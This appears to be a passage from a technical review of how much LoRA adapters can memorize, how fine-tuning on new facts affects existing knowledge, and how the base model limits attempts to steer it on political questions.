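Unlike a trait, a list of unrelated facts has no common direction, so an adapter has to store each fact separately. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much an adapter can store by training adapters on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits in total. Because the tokens are random, a model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits only by remembering some of it. If the trained model needs 200 bits to encode a sequence, it has stored the other 504.

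On a tiny model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained weight, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40 and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.39. The rank-16 adapter has 16 times as many weights as the rank-1 adapter, so it stored about 23 times as much in total. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, and those figures were still rising when training stopped. On the smaller Qwen model, an adapter on the per-token layers stored more than four times as much as an attention adapter of about the same size.

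These figures can be used to estimate whether steering data would fill an adapter. According to Thinking Machines, memorizing ordinary training text takes at most about 1 bit per token, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could store about 6 million bits. *PoliTune*'s larger DPO set has 2,800 pairs. Even at 1,000 tokens per pair, they would take at most about 2.8 million bits and fit in a rank-1 adapter, and *PoliTune* used rank 16. Maiya and colleagues' 14 million tokens per character would not fit in a rank-1 adapter but would take up only a small part of a rank-64 adapter.

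In practice, training uses far less capacity than that. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 addition problems. It stored only about 193 bits about those examples beyond what it needed for addition in general.

The estimate is rough because Tan and colleagues measured capacity on small models and meaningless text. It also covers only storage, and an adapter may have room for every sentence in its training data and still not change how the model reasons from those sentences.

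### New facts and lost knowledge

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained rank-1 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on between 1 and 3,000 real facts that the model didn't know, then tested the model on 21,036 facts in all. The adapters covered only the per-token layers.

The researchers asked the model each question ten times, each time after a different set of four example questions and answers, and recorded whether it answered correctly every time, sometimes or never. They counted a question as knowledge gained if it moved up a category and as knowledge lost if it moved down. The table gives the results for training on new facts alone.

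| New facts in training | Trained facts answered correctly | Score for knowledge gained | Score for knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.021 | 0.245 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.060 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.067 | 0.172 |
| 500 | 100% | 0.096 | 0.195 |
| 3,000 | 98% | 0.222 | 0.235 |

Even at rank 1, the adapter learned nearly all of the 3,000 facts. Its roughly 1.8 million weights can hold about 3.5 million bits, using Tan and colleagues' lower figure. The 3,000 facts would need only 300,000 bits, even at a generous 100 bits per answer.

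Limited adapter capacity can't explain the lost knowledge either, because training on ten facts did slightly more damage than training on 3,000. The model seems to have picked up habits from the tiny training set. Before training, it declined to answer 15% of the questions, for example by replying that it couldn't verify the information. After training on ten facts, it never declined. The number of different answers it gave fell from 48,136 to 22,804, and it named the French town of Alençon 9,393 times.

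Pletenev and colleagues lowered the loss score for the 3,000-fact adapter from 0.235 to 0.149 by mixing in ten familiar facts for every new one. But the model learned only 48% of the new facts in the same ten passes, which they attribute to slower learning. They didn't report the same test at higher ranks, so a larger adapter might have learned faster or done less damage.

The disappearance of refusals is a bad sign for steering on complex topics. *PoliTune*'s preferred answers, like the facts in this experiment, are stated confidently, and a model that learns from them to always give a definite answer may stop expressing uncertainty. Raising the rank would not fix this unless some of the training examples expressed uncertainty.

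### What the base model contributes

The clearest evidence that the base model's knowledge matters comes from keeping the adapter the same size while changing the model. Gröger and colleagues repeated their experiment on 15 versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published copies from different stages of its training. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, training one vector per layer already raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science and expert questions, however, training an adapter was no better than always giving the most common answer until the base model had been trained on 105 billion tokens.

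An adapter for carbon taxes could run into the same problem. If a small model contains little information about who ends up paying such a tax, training the adapter on a few thousand partisan answers is unlikely to supply it, whatever the adapter's rank.

The base model's political lean also makes some training targets harder than others. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used Pew survey questions to train a model on the positions of opposing political groups. Before training, the model gave the liberal group's position on 82% of the held-out questions. Training towards the conservative group therefore has to change far more answers than training towards the liberal group.

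The untrained model could also identify which answer belonged to a named group on only 13% of the questions. Extra training on this matching task improved both recognition and steerability. In that case, the model seems to have lacked knowledge of who holds which view, and different training data supplied it.

The base model can limit what an adapter learns more under some training objectives than others. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit codes in the training data of a rank-4 adapter. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of that information. Reinforcement learning, with the same adapter capacity, stored none of it, because the model almost never guessed the right code and so was almost never rewarded for it. A method like Phan and colleagues' equal-treatment training could have a similar problem. It rewards the best of the model's own answers, so it can't reinforce a well-balanced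 answer on a topic if the model never writes one.

### Rank and data on political questions

Graham and colleagues trained Gemma adapters for economics, music, food safety and workplace advice on political data, using rank 64 and the same training settings for each. Some adapters spread their slant much more evenly across subjects than others, so the training data can make spillover broad or patchy even when the rank is fixed.

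Skobelev and colleagues instead varied the amount of data, training adapters on from 8 answers to 4.7 million individual answers to one American survey, with the same training settings. When the task was to choose among fixed options, a low-rank adapter was large enough to come close to the human diversity of opinion, and the amount of data determined the result.

Written answers on contested topics need a different experiment. Researchers could train on one set of political answers at ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64 and with full fine-tuning, tune the learning rate for each, and report every topic separately. If training fails to change a stance at rank 1 but changes it at rank 64, the rank-1 adapter was too small for the training it received. If full fine-tuning also fails to change it, the researchers should look at the data and the base model. They would have to score the arguments as well as the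 verdicts, because a rank-1 adapter might get every verdict right without improving the arguments.
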